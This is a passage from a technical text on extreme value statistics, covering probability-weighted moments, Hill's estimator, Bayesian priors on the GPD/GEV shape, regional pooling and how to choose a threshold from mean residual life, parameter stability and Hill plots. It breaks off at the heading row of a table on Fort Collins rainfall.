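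For five excesses of 2, 4, 7, 12 and 30, the estimate of α₀ is their mean, 11. The weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the estimate of α₁ is (2 + 3 + 3.5 + 3)/5 = 2.3. Then α₀ − 2α₁ = 6.4, which gives ξ = 2 − 11/6.4 = 0.28 and σ_u = 50.6/6.4 = 7.9. If the largest excess were 20 instead of 30, ξ would be −0.05, so PWM estimates still depend on the largest observation. Five values are far too few for a real analysis.

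*L-moments* are combinations of these averages that are easier to interpret. The first, λ₁, is the mean. The second, λ₂ = α₀ − 2α₁, is half the expected difference between two random observations and measures spread. The third, λ₃, measures asymmetry by comparing the gaps between three observations. The GPD shape is 2 − λ₁/λ₂, and PWM and L-moments give the same estimates.

For the GEV, the shape depends only on the L-skewness τ₃ = λ₃/λ₂, through

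$$\frac{3^{\xi}-1}{2^{\xi}-1}=\frac{3+\tau_3}{2}.$$

The scale and location follow from λ₂ and λ₁:

$$\sigma=\frac{\xi\lambda_2}{\Gamma(1-\xi)(2^\xi-1)},\qquad \mu=\lambda_1-\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Gamma(1-\xi)-1\right],$$

where Γ is the gamma function. The equation for ξ needs a numerical solution, but hydrologists often use an approximation that Martins and Stedinger (2002), in *Cross correlations among estimators of shape*, reproduce:

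$$\xi\approx-7.8590\,c-2.9554\,c^2,\qquad c=\frac{2}{3+\tau_3}-\frac{\log 2}{\log 3}.$$

It is accurate for shapes between −0.5 and 0.5. An L-skewness of 0.170 gives ξ = 0, and 0.236 gives ξ = 0.10.

PWM estimates are consistent for ξ below 1, where the mean is finite, and asymptotically normal for ξ below 1/2, where the variance is finite. In large samples they are somewhat less precise than ML estimates. For the GPD with ξ = 0, the variance of the shape estimate is 4/(3k) with PWM and 1/k with ML. In the river example, the standard error of the shape estimate is 0.082 with PWM and 0.078 with ML.

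*Improving Probability-Weighted Moment Methods for the Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* (Diebolt, Guillou and colleagues, 2008) raises the upper limit on ξ by giving less weight to the largest values. The version tested is asymptotically normal for ξ below 1.5. *Multi-Quantile Estimators for the Parameters of Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* (Lin, Kong and Azencott, 2024) estimates the parameters from several quantiles of the maxima. These estimators are consistent and asymptotically normal for every ξ.

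### Why hydrologists prefer moments in small samples

River and rainfall records often contain only a few dozen maxima. Hosking, Wallis and Wood (1985), in *Estimation of the generalized extreme-value distribution by the method of probability-weighted moments*, showed that PWM estimates for the GEV have low variance and no severe bias. In their simulations with samples of 15 to 100, the PWM estimates had lower bias and variance than ML estimates.

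Hosking and Wallis reached a similar conclusion for the GPD in 1987. They found that both ordinary moments and PWM had smaller bias and RMSE than ML in samples of fewer than 500, according to *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model* (Ashkar and Tatsambon, 2007). Ordinary moments were better than PWM when ξ was negative or near zero, while PWM was better when ξ was above 0.2. Hosking and Wallis recommended ML only for very large samples with ξ below −0.2.

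Part of the case against ML came from failures of the fitting software. With ξ = −0.4, Hosking and Wallis's algorithm failed to converge in over 41% of samples of 15 and over 14% of samples of 25. Ashkar and Tatsambon repeated the comparison with a newer algorithm, which never failed in 1,000 samples for each combination of shape and sample size. The table shows the RMSE of the estimated level that one excess in 100 exceeds, as a percentage of the true level.

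| True ξ | ML, k = 25 | Ordinary moments, k = 25 | PWM, k = 25 | ML, k = 100 | Ordinary moments, k = 100 | PWM, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 81 | 56 | 59 | 37 | 31 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 38 | 46 | 27 | 23 | 25 |
| 0 | 36 | 29 | 34 | 18 | 16 | 19 |
| −0.2 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| −0.4 | 16 | 18 | 23 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Maximum likelihood (ML) is less accurate for heavy tails in small samples even when the algorithm works. The gap is much smaller with 100 excesses, and ML is the most accurate method for ξ = −0.4. For the 0.9 quantile of the excesses, the methods hardly differ, except that ordinary moments do worse at ξ = 0.4.

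Moment methods can also give a fitted upper bound that is below some of the data. Applying PWM to excesses of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 gives ξ = −1.5 and σ_u = 14, so the upper bound is 9.3, which is below the largest excess. Ashkar and Tatsambon found that this happened with PWM in 22% of samples of size 100 when the true ξ was −0.4, and in 1.6% when it was 0. It cannot happen with ML, because data above the bound have a likelihood of zero. Ashkar and Tatsambon therefore recommend ML for ξ below −0.2.

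Coles and Dixon (1999), in *Likelihood-based inference for extreme value models*, offered a different explanation for the success of PWM. They compared the methods by simulation and applied them to yearly maximum sea levels at 58 sites on the British coast. They argued that PWM assumes a finite mean, and so a shape below 1, regardless of the data. When they built the same assumption into ML, it outperformed PWM.

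Diebolt and colleagues correctly reply that PWM estimates can still be calculated when the true ξ is above 1, but the estimates themselves cannot exceed 1. The PWM estimate for the GPD is 2 − λ₁/λ₂, where λ₁ is the mean excess and λ₂ is half the average difference between two excesses. Because excesses are positive, λ₂ ≤ λ₁, so the estimate is at most 1. The estimate from ordinary moments, ½(1 − mean²/variance), is always below ½. These upper bounds rule out the implausibly heavy tails that ML sometimes produces. They help when the true ξ is well below them, but cause bias when it is near or above them.

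The choice of method can matter even with a reasonably long record. Diebolt and colleagues fitted the GEV to yearly maximum daily rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado, from 1948 to 2001. PWM gave ξ = 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.55, while ML gave 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.63. The intervals largely overlap, but the 100-year level is 14% higher with ML than with PWM.

### Hill's estimator and Weissman's quantile

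Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator is for power-law tails only. Let $Y_{(1)}\le\dots\le Y_{(n)}$ be the ordered observations, and use the (k + 1)-th largest as the threshold. The estimator is the average logarithm of the ratio between each larger observation and the threshold:

$$H=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{Y_{(n-i+1)}}{Y_{(n-k)}}.$$

If the tail is exactly a power law, these logarithms are exponential with mean ξ, so their average estimates ξ. Ishay Weissman's 1978 formula then extrapolates from the threshold to the quantile at level 1 − p:

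$$\hat x_p=Y_{(n-k)}\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{H}.$$

Suppose the six largest of 1,000 observations are 10, 11, 12, 14, 18 and 30. The threshold is 10, and the ratios of the other five values to it have logarithms 0.095, 0.182, 0.336, 0.588 and 1.099. Their average is 0.46. For p = 0.0001, k/(np) = 50, and the quantile estimate is 10 × 50^0.46, or about 60.

Hill's estimator has a large-sample variance of ξ²/k, compared with (1 + ξ)²/k for ML. With k = 200 and ξ = 0.1, its standard error is 0.007, one-eleventh of ML's. With ξ = 0.3, a plausible value for share returns, the standard errors are 0.021 for Hill's estimator and 0.092 for ML.

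This precision comes from assuming that σ_u = ξu. Under that assumption, the GPD quantile formula becomes Weissman's formula, and only one parameter is left to estimate. In the river example, ξu is 0.1 × 50 = 5, but the true scale is 10. Hill's estimator would average 0.18 instead of the true 0.10, with a standard error of only about 0.01. Weissman's formula would give about 133 for the 0.9999 quantile instead of 119.9, and about 310 for the one-in-a-million level instead of 219.

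Adding 50 to every flow would raise ξu to 10, and the assumption would then hold exactly. Hill's estimator would give the right shape, and subtracting 50 from the resulting quantile would give the right level. The estimate therefore depends on where the measurement scale starts. In the example with six observations, adding 10 to each value reduces H from 0.46 to 0.27, and the quantile falls from 60 to 48 after subtracting the 10 again. The shift doesn't change the ML or PWM estimates of the shape, because both use only the excesses.

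Hill's estimator changes when a constant is added to all the data. This matters for quantities with an arbitrary zero, such as temperature or the height of a river above a gauge mark. It matters less for financial losses, where zero has a natural meaning and ξ is clearly positive. Belzile and Davison illustrate the problem with 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, Italy. The 100-year level from Weissman's formula rose steadily as they included more exceedances, whereas the levels from ML and L-moments stayed nearly constant. The choice of k, the number of exceedances, is therefore particularly important for Hill's estimator.

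The *moment estimator* of Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan, published in 1989, extends Hill's idea to shapes of any sign. It also uses the average of the squared logarithms. If $M_1$ is Hill's estimate and $M_2$ is that average, the estimator is

$$\hat\xi=M_1+1-\frac12\left(1-\frac{M_1^2}{M_2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For an exact power law, M₂ is twice M₁², so the last two terms cancel and Hill's estimate remains. In the example, M₁ = 0.46 and M₂ = 0.34, which gives ξ = 0.15. For positive ξ, the estimator's variance is (1 + ξ²)/k, between those of Hill's estimator and ML. The estimator still requires a positive threshold and changes when the data are shifted.

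### Priors and penalties on the shape

Small samples contain little information about ξ, so another approach is to add information through a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values of ξ are plausible before one sees the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a curve over the parameter values. A Bayesian analysis averages over those values, weighted by the curve, while penalised or generalised ML uses the values at its highest point.

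Coles and Dixon's penalty multiplies the likelihood by 1 if ξ ≤ 0, by 0 if ξ ≥ 1, and otherwise by

$$P(\xi)=\exp\left\{-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{1-\xi}-1\right)^{\alpha}\right\},$$

as UCAR's *Generalized MLE per Martins and Stedinger*, a set of reading-group slides, presents it. With λ = α = 1, the factor is 0.89 at ξ = 0.1, 0.37 at 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.8. It hardly affects moderate shapes but makes very heavy tails unlikely. It does nothing to stop the estimate from being too low.

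Martins and Stedinger's prior for the shape is a beta distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, which limits the estimate on both sides. It has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so about two thirds of its probability lies between −0.02 and 0.22. With 50 yearly maxima, the data and the prior have roughly equal weight.

For true shapes between 0 and 0.4, their estimates of high quantiles were substantially better than those from ordinary moments and L-moments. According to the slides, a two-parameter GEV fitted by ML was still better in a narrow region when ξ was 0.10, and data with a negative shape need a different prior. The prior has less influence as the sample grows, so the large-sample properties are those of ML.

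In *Reference Priors for the Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, Zhang and Shaby compared a beta prior with priors designed to contain as little information as possible. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 50 maxima with μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = 0.15, for which the true 100-year level is 6.6. The RMSE of the estimated level was 1.5 with the beta prior and about 3.1 with the others. But the beta prior's 95% intervals contained the true level only 86% of the time, compared with about 94% for the other priors.

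The direction of the errors suggests that the beta distribution was applied to ξ itself. Martins and Stedinger use the opposite sign convention, so this would centre the prior on −0.10 instead of 0.10. The low coverage would then be due to the misplaced prior and would not be evidence against the original one. Even so, the RMSE was half as large, partly because averaging over uncertain shapes with a vague prior overestimated the level by 1.3. In simulations with ξ = 0.2, the RMSE advantage disappeared at about 120 maxima.

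Zhang and Shaby proved that for the GEV, some standard rules for constructing vague priors, including Jeffreys's rule, give a prior whose product with the likelihood has an infinite integral. This product cannot be scaled into a probability distribution, so any results calculated from it are meaningless.

### Pooling sites

Data from nearby sites can help estimate the shape parameter ξ. Zhang and Shaby fitted the GEV to yearly maxima of a fire-weather index at four Californian stations from 1973 to 2018. With vague priors, ξ was above 0.7 at one station and between −0.25 and 0.15 at another less than 140 kilometres away. The weather may differ between the stations, but a difference this large may also come from having only 46 maxima at each.

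In a regional analysis, hydrologists estimate the location and scale from each site's own record and the shape from many sites together. The simplest version averages the sites' shape estimates. A more flexible version uses regression to relate the shape to basin characteristics, such as drainage area, slope and elevation. The regression can also estimate the shape for a river without a gauge.

The gain depends on how many independent storms or floods the records contain, because one storm may produce the yearly maximum at several sites. In simulations by Martins and Stedinger, the correlation between the shape estimates at two sites was approximately the correlation between their flows raised to a power, which was between 2.4 and 3.1 for the GEV and about 1.8 for the GPD. For example, if ξ = 0.1 and the flows have a correlation of 0.7, the GEV shape estimates have a correlation of about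 0.37.

Suppose the standard error of the shape parameter is 0.10 at each of ten sites. Averaging the estimates would reduce it to 0.03 if they were independent, but only to 0.07 if every pair had a correlation of 0.4. Pooling also introduces a bias if the true shapes differ in ways the regression does not capture.

The table compares the methods. The ranges apply to the true value of ξ.

| Estimator | Valid range of ξ | Strength | Weakness |
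|---|---|---|---|
| ML | Consistent above −1, normal above −1/2 | Precise in large samples; extends to trends and censoring | Erratic in small samples; unbounded likelihood below −1 |
| PWM and L-moments | Consistent below 1, normal below 1/2 | Simple and stable in small samples | Estimate cannot exceed 1; upper bound can fall below the data |
| Ordinary moments (GPD) | Consistent below 1/2 | Often lowest RMSE in small samples with moderate ξ | Estimate cannot reach 1/2; upper bound can fall below the data |
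| Hill with Weissman | Above 0 | Smallest variance, ξ²/k | Changes when the data are shifted; can have a large bias |
| Moment estimator | Any sign | Simple formula | Changes when the data are shifted; less precise than Hill for ξ above 0 |
| Coles and Dixon's penalty | As for ML, but below 1 | Prevents very heavy tails | Does not prevent estimates that are too low |
| Martins and Stedinger's prior | −0.5 to 0.5 | Large gains with about 50 maxima or fewer | Misleading if the prior is in the wrong place |
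| Regional pooling | As for the estimator at each site | Uses data from many records | Sites may differ, and shared storms reduce the gain |

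## The bias-variance trade-off in choosing a threshold

Every method of fitting the GPD uses the exceedances over a threshold that the analyst chooses. A low threshold causes bias because it includes observations that do not follow the GPD closely, and more data above the same threshold would not correct the fit. A high threshold leaves few observations, which increases the variance, as a long block does in the block maxima method.

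The limiting shape for normal data is zero, so the bias can be measured by how far the estimated shape is from zero in a very large sample. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD by ML to ten million simulated normal exceedances, which left almost no variance. The estimated shape was −0.123 with the threshold at the 90% quantile, −0.117 at the 95% quantile and −0.088 at the 99% quantile. The bias therefore shrinks slowly as the threshold rises.

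Suppose we have only 10,000 normal observations. A threshold at the 90% quantile leaves 1,000 exceedances and a standard error for ξ of about 0.028. A threshold at the 99% quantile leaves 100 exceedances and a standard error of about 0.091. The RMSE against the limiting shape is almost the same for both, 0.126 at the 90% quantile and 0.127 at the 99% quantile, but the squared error is nearly all bias at the lower threshold and about half variance at the higher one.

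### Why the threshold is not fitted like the other parameters

Maximum likelihood can estimate the scale and the shape but not the threshold u. The likelihood has one factor for each exceedance, so changing u changes which observations it includes. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012), in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification*, identify these varying sample sizes as the obstacle to comparing likelihoods directly.

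The river from the earlier examples shows how badly the comparison can go. When excesses follow a GPD exactly, their log-likelihood at the true parameters is on average

$$-k\,(\log\sigma_u+1+\xi).$$

Log-likelihoods at different thresholds can't be compared, because they are computed from different sets of exceedances and their ranking can change with the units. The river has 200 exceedances of 50 cubic metres per second, with σ_u = 10 and ξ = 0.1, which gives a log-likelihood of about −680. It has 32 exceedances of 70, with σ_u = 12 and the same ξ, which gives about −115, so the higher threshold has the higher log-likelihood. If we measure the flow in hundreds of cubic metres per second, the scales become 0.10 and 0.12, the log-likelihoods become about 240 and 33, and the ranking reverses, although the GPD is exactly right above both thresholds. With a fixed data set, a change of units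 adds the same constant to the log-likelihood of every model, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

A model that also describes the observations below u avoids the problem, because it is fitted to all the data at every candidate threshold. Such models can treat u as a parameter. However, the ordinary observations, which are the great majority, then influence the choice of u, and describing them poorly can distort the estimated tail.

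With the plain GPD, the analyst has to choose the threshold u before fitting. Choosing it after seeing the estimates adds a separate bias. Suppose someone fits the river data above 50 and above 70 and reports whichever fit has the lighter tail. The two shape estimates have standard errors of 0.078 and 0.19, and each is close to unbiased in large samples, but the smaller of the two averages about 0.03 when the true shape is 0.10. Trying more thresholds increases this bias. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the search, because its formula treats u as fixed in advance.

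Real data often allow more than one defensible threshold. Scarrott and MacDonald analysed daily rainfall at Fort Collins, Colorado, with several thresholds. A threshold of 0.395 inches, with over 1,000 exceedances, gave ξ = 0.21, while one of 1.2 inches, with 138 exceedances, gave ξ = 0.003. Together with the fitted scales, these values imply that, of the days with more than 1.2 inches, one in 1,000 would bring more than 8.9 inches according to the first fit and 5.7 inches according to the second. Both thresholds were consistent with the general guidelines for reading the standard diagnostic plot, so someone who preferred a small culvert could defend the second in good faith.

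The remedy is to choose the threshold, or the rule for setting it, without using the final estimate. Reporting the estimate at other reasonable thresholds as well shows how much it depends on the choice, but the analyst still needs a rule for deciding which number to use.

### The second-order condition

The limit theorem for exceedances guarantees that the tail approaches a GPD, but it does not give the rate. To calculate the bias, theorists add a *second-order condition*, which requires the gap between the tail and its limit to shrink in a regular way. Two quantities describe this gap.

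The function A(t) gives its size and sign at the level that one observation in t exceeds. For a smooth tail and a GPD fit, Belzile and Davison identify A(t) as the penultimate shape at that level minus the limiting shape. For normal data, the penultimate shape found earlier for t = 100 is −0.127 and the limiting shape is zero, so A(100) is −0.127.

The second-order parameter ρ, which is zero or negative, determines how fast the gap shrinks. Far out in the tail, multiplying t by a factor c multiplies the gap by about $c^{\rho}$. If ρ = −1, moving from the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level cuts the gap to about a tenth. If ρ = −0.1, the same step removes only about a fifth of it. If ρ = 0, the gap still goes to zero, but more slowly than any negative power of t.

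The gap also depends on the model the estimator assumes. If the data follow a GPD exactly, ML has no gap at any threshold. For Hill's estimator, which assumes a pure power law, the same data generally have ρ = −ξ, so with a shape of 0.1 the gap hardly shrinks as the threshold rises. This is why Hill's estimate for the river averaged 0.18 instead of 0.10.

Drees (2011), in *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, concludes from cases like this that the ML estimator can be the better choice even when ξ is certainly positive. Its variance is larger, but it may use many more exceedances before a significant bias appears.

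### The best number of exceedances

The trade-off is easiest to work out for Hill's estimator. Its threshold is the (k + 1)-th largest observation, so a large k means a low threshold. For large samples, Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova (2019), in *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis*, give the mean squared error as

$$\frac{\xi^2}{k}+\frac{A(n/k)^2}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

The first term is the variance, which falls as k grows. The second is the squared bias. As k grows, n/k falls, so the threshold moves towards the middle of the data and the gap A(n/k) widens.

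To find the best k we need a form for A. The usual choice is $A(t)=\beta t^{\rho}$ with ρ below zero, where β sets the size of the gap. This form covers what is known as the Hall–Welsh class of heavy-tailed distributions. According to *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (2026), the class includes the Burr, Fréchet, Student-t and log-logistic distributions, among others. The mean squared error becomes

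$$\frac{\xi^2}{k}+\frac{\beta^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{-2\rho}.$$

Its derivative with respect to k is zero when

$$\frac{\xi^2}{k^2}=\frac{-2\rho\,\beta^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\,n^{2\rho}\,k^{-2\rho-1},$$

and collecting the powers of k gives

$$k^{1-2\rho}=\frac{\xi^2(1-\rho)^2\,n^{-2\rho}}{-2\rho\,\beta^2}.$$

Some papers define A with an extra factor of ξ, as $A(t)=\xi\beta t^{\rho}$. The ξ² then cancels, leaving no ξ in the formula. Belzile and Davison give the formula in this form. An analyst who takes β from one convention and the formula from the other will get the wrong k.

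For example, a Burr distribution in which an observation exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x²) has ξ = β = 0.5 and ρ = −1. With n = 10,000, the formula gives k³ = 2 × 10⁸, so the best k is about 585. Mixing the conventions would give 928. The table shows what happens when k is smaller or larger than 585.

| k | Standard deviation | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
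| 585 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 3,000 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.076 |

Any k between 300 and 1,000 gives an error within 18% of the minimum, so a rough choice adds little error here. Setting the threshold far too low adds much more. At k = 3,000 the standard deviation is tiny, and an analyst who looked only at that would confidently report a shape of about 0.58. For this Burr distribution, the actual bias at k = 3,000 is about 0.094, slightly larger than the formula gives, because the formula keeps only the leading term of the bias.

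### Why a fixed percentage cannot be right

In the formula for the best k, the sample size n appears with the power −2ρ/(1 − 2ρ), which is between 0 and 1. The best k therefore grows with the sample, but the best fraction k/n shrinks. The next table continues the example and adds a rule that always keeps the largest 10% of the data.

| n | Best k | Best k as a share of n | RMSE at the best k | RMSE with the largest 10% |
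|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 585 | 5.8% | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 2,714 | 2.7% | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,599 | 1.3% | 0.005 | 0.025 |

With a thousand observations, the 10% rule is as good as the best choice. With a million, it is about five times worse than the best choice, and its error has stopped falling. A fixed percentage puts the threshold at the same quantile of the distribution whatever the sample size, so the gap between the tail and its limit does not shrink as the sample grows. More data reduce the variance but not the bias caused by this gap.

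Scarrott and MacDonald therefore call fixed-quantile rules inappropriate in theory, but note that practitioners often use them. The theory requires k to grow without bound and k/n to go to zero as the sample grows, but it does not determine k for a single sample of 3,000 days. The table suggests that a fixed percentage does limited harm if it happens to suit the sample size, but the analyst cannot check whether it does without knowing β and ρ.

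### Slow convergence and the unknown ρ

Substituting the best k into the error formula shows how accurate the estimate can be. The RMSE falls in proportion to

$$n^{\rho/(1-2\rho)}.$$

Bücher and Zhou derive the same convergence rate for the ML and PWM estimators. Halving the error takes four times as much data when the model holds exactly, and eight times as much when ρ = −1, where the rate is $n^{-1/3}$. For a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, ρ = −1/3 and halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

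Bücher and Zhou list normal, gamma and Weibull data (other than the exponential special case) as having ρ = 0, which means that no power of n describes the improvement. The earlier example with exceedance probability $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$ is a Weibull distribution whose gap is 1/log t. Halving that gap requires going from the one-in-100 level to the one-in-10,000 level, and halving it again requires the one-in-100-million level, which is beyond any realistic record.

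Drees gives an equally awkward heavy-tailed case, a Pareto distribution disturbed by a logarithmic factor. The squared bias dominates the variance once k is of larger order than log² n, which is about 85 for 10,000 observations and about 190 for a million. The constant multiplying log² n also matters, so these are not recommended values of k, but they show how little k can grow when the data increase a hundredfold.

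This would be manageable if the analyst knew ρ. *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient* (2013) stresses that this second-order parameter determines both the best rate and the best fraction, and that it is unknown in general. In the example with 10,000 observations, changing ρ alone from −1 to −0.5 reduces the best k from 585 to 150.

Estimating ρ from the data is hardly possible because ρ describes a small departure from the limit, in the part of the sample with the fewest observations, and its estimators need their own choice of k. Drees calls the problem notoriously difficult at moderate sample sizes, and Belzile and Davison find the estimates far too noisy to be useful. *Generalized Rényi statistics* (2024) points out that nobody can verify the second-order condition itself in practice.

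Fixing ρ at a guessed value can give a more accurate shape estimate than estimating ρ from the data. Schneider and colleagues tested a method of choosing k for Hill's estimator with the true ρ, with ρ fixed at −1, and with ρ estimated. For the Student-t distribution, where −1 is far from the true value, the RMSE of the shape estimate was 0.09, 0.12 and 0.14 respectively. For a Burr distribution, where −1 is the true value, estimating ρ raised the RMSE from 0.34 to 0.40. Estimating ρ did slightly better than fixing it only for the Cauchy distribution, where ρ = −2. Automatic methods that estimate the best k from data often fix ρ for this reason.

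### A good threshold for the shape or for the quantile

The calculation so far minimises the error in ξ, but most analysts want a quantile. In very large samples the same k is best for both, because Weissman's quantile formula raises a large number to the power of the estimated ξ, and the error in that estimate dominates the other errors in the quantile. In samples of ordinary size, the best k for ξ and the best k for the quantile can differ.

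Schneider and colleagues simulated samples of 500 from the Cauchy distribution and estimated the one-in-1,000 level. They compared several rules for choosing k, the number of exceedances, with the k that is best for estimating the shape. One rule, which keeps fewer exceedances than that in large samples, made the RMSE of the shape 47% larger but the RMSE of the quantile 35% smaller. Because the shape enters the exponent, overestimating it produces a much larger overestimate of the quantile, so it helps to avoid the upward bias that comes with a large k. With 5,000 observations, the rule's quantile error was 10% larger than that of the best k for the shape. On a distribution for which the bias of Hill's estimator is negative, its quantile error was eight times as large at n = 500.

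Ferreira, de Haan and Peng (2003), in *On optimising the estimation of high quantiles of a probability distribution*, therefore choose the sample fraction to optimise the quantile estimate directly. Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues, in *Tail Index Estimation*, argue more broadly that minimising the large-sample mean squared error works poorly in finite samples. Belzile and Davison agree that minimising the error in ξ looks like the wrong aim when the target is a quantile, but they found it competitive in their simulations.

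With the GPD the difference between the two aims can be much greater, because the limiting ξ may be a poor guide to the tail at the levels of interest. Lognormal data have a limiting shape of zero, but when Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to a million lognormal exceedances of the 80% quantile, they got ξ = 0.28. That is a large error if the aim is to estimate the limit, yet the resulting estimate of the 0.999 quantile was only 2.8% too high. Fixing ξ at zero at the same threshold gave about half the true quantile. The biased shape is therefore better for estimating this quantile, but at levels far beyond 0.999 its estimates will be much too high, because it implies a power-law tail that lognormal data don't have.

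Errors in the scale and the shape also tend to cancel, as in the river example. For the summer rainfall at Padua, thresholds of 13.6, 37.9 and 53.1 millimetres left 663, 100 and 34 exceedances, and the ML estimates of ξ were 0.08, 0.24 and 0.09. The estimated 100-year levels were 110, 125 and 117 millimetres, a variation of 14%, while the shape estimates varied threefold. An analyst who judged thresholds only by the stability of ξ would overestimate how much the choice affects the 100-year level.

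Drees notes that a noticeable bias may be unacceptable in an insurance premium but tolerable in a risk measure, if accepting it reduces the variance. Drees concludes that a data set has no single optimal u or k, because the optimum depends on the estimator and on how the result is used.

### No sharp boundary

Most data have no point where ordinary values end and extreme ones begin, although the phrase "choosing the threshold" suggests one. Drees warns against treating the GPD as the true model above some threshold u, since it is almost always only an approximation that improves gradually as u increases. Belzile and Davison say the same of real data, and they mostly excluded distributions with a sharp change to a GPD from their simulations because such a change makes the problem easier than it is in practice.

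Belzile and Davison's simulations also included a benchmark, the threshold whose estimate of the 0.999 quantile came closest to the true value, which is unknown for real data. For samples of 2,000, this threshold usually lay between the 87% and 90% quantiles, which leaves 200 to 260 exceedances. They take this as a sign that the estimators' variability matters as much as threshold selection. For a record of that length, a threshold that is somewhat too low is often a smaller mistake than one that leaves 20 or 30 exceedances, except when the tail converges slowly.

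## Choosing a threshold from graphs and fixed rules

The analyst has to choose a threshold even without a sharp boundary in the data. The traditional way is to repeat a calculation at many candidate thresholds, plot the results, and choose the lowest threshold above which the results behave as the GPD predicts. According to *Threshold Selection*, a guide to the Python package pyextremes, the package's plots by default use 100 thresholds between the 90% quantile and the tenth-largest value. Other analysts instead apply a fixed rule, such as keeping the largest 10% of the data.

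### Mean residual life plots

The *mean residual life plot*, which Davison and Smith introduced in their 1990 paper, shows the average excess over each candidate threshold v. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, threshold stability makes this average a straight line:

$$E[Y-v\mid Y>v]=\frac{\sigma_u+\xi(v-u)}{1-\xi},\qquad v\ge u.$$

The slope is ξ/(1 − ξ), so the line is flat for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded one. In the river example the slope is 0.11, so the average excess rises from 11.1 at a threshold of 50 to 13.3 at a threshold of 70. The analyst draws confidence intervals around the averages and looks for the lowest threshold above which one straight line passes through all the intervals.

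The right-hand side of the plot matters most for extrapolation, but it depends on few observations. The average excess over 50 comes from 200 flows and has a standard error of 0.9. The average over 70 comes from 32 flows and has a standard error of 2.6, which is more than the rise of 2.2 that the analyst is trying to detect, so a record from this river could easily show a flat or falling line.

The curve is also jagged by construction. Between two neighbouring observations, the same values stay above the threshold, and raising the threshold lowers every excess by the same amount, so the curve falls with a slope of −1. It jumps up when the threshold passes the next observation, and the jumps become large when only a few exceedances remain.

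This plot left two defensible thresholds for daily rainfall at Fort Collins. It is roughly straight above 0.395 inches, but the averages depart from that line above 1.2 inches, and the line is outside the confidence intervals above 2.7 inches. An analyst who starts at 1.2 inches instead finds an almost flat line. The pyextremes guide describes this plot as the least useful of the graphical methods because it is hard to interpret.

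### Parameter stability plots

A *parameter stability plot* shows the fitted shape at each threshold, usually next to a plot of the *modified scale*, σ_v − ξv. Both should stay flat above a good threshold. In the river example, the modified scale is 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 at a threshold of 50 and 12 − 0.1 × 70 = 5 at 70. The usual advice is to take the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees with those at all higher thresholds, allowing for the confidence intervals.

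Estimates at nearby thresholds share most of their data, so they are similar even when all of them are wrong. If the GPD holds above both thresholds, the ML shape estimates from k₁ exceedances and from the largest k₂ of them have a correlation of about √(k₂/k₁). For the river, raising the threshold to reduce the exceedances from 200 to 180 changes the shape estimate by only about 0.03, while each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08. Estimates over a run of such thresholds look like a plateau on a graph, but the plateau may be well above or below the true shape.

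Confidence intervals at high thresholds are also so wide that they contain nearly any estimate from a lower threshold, so the chosen threshold tends to be too low. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2024), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, show this with 1,000 simulated values that follow an exact GPD above 1.0. Judging by the intervals, any threshold above 0.3 might be acceptable, although the estimates look more stable above 0.8. The plot also changes with the set of candidate thresholds.

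Belzile and Davison's explicit version of this reading usually gave very low thresholds. This did little harm in their simulations with 2,000 observations, where its errors were similar to those of more elaborate methods. But the plot can be flat before the shape reaches its limit. In their very large normal sample, the shape hardly moved between the 90% and 95% quantiles although it was still far from zero, the limit for normal data.

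Some analysts plot the estimated return level against the threshold to see directly how much the choice affects it. The return level often varies less with the threshold than the parameters do. But the pyextremes guide calls plotting the return level the most dangerous of the techniques, because an analyst can pick the threshold that gives the desired result.

### Hill plots

For heavy tails, the *Hill plot* shows Hill's estimate against k, the number of exceedances. The analyst looks for a stable stretch and takes the largest k within it. The path is rough because Hill's estimate is a running average:

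$$H_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}Z_i,\qquad Z_i=i\,\log\frac{Y_{(n-i+1)}}{Y_{(n-i)}}.$$

For an exact power law, the Z_i are independent exponential variables with mean ξ, so the total error k(H_k − ξ) is a random walk and can drift or level off by chance. If ξ = 0.3, adding one more observation typically moves the estimate by about 0.03 when k = 10 and by 0.0006 when k = 500. The plot is therefore jagged on the left. It is smooth on the right, but the threshold there is low and the bias can be large.

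The six largest values in the earlier example, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18 and 30, happen to give a very flat path, with estimates of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.46 and 0.46 for k = 1 to 5. But the last estimate has a standard error of about 0.21, so the flatness is almost no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

Plotting against the logarithm of k gives more room to the highest observations. Scarrott and MacDonald report that this helps when the tail is not an exact power law, but does not settle the choice. They also recall Resnick's name for the original, the "Hill horror plot". Their own Hill plot for Fort Collins disagrees with the GPD fits:

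| Threshold (inches) | GPD shape by ML | Hill's estimate of the shape | Hill plot near this threshold |
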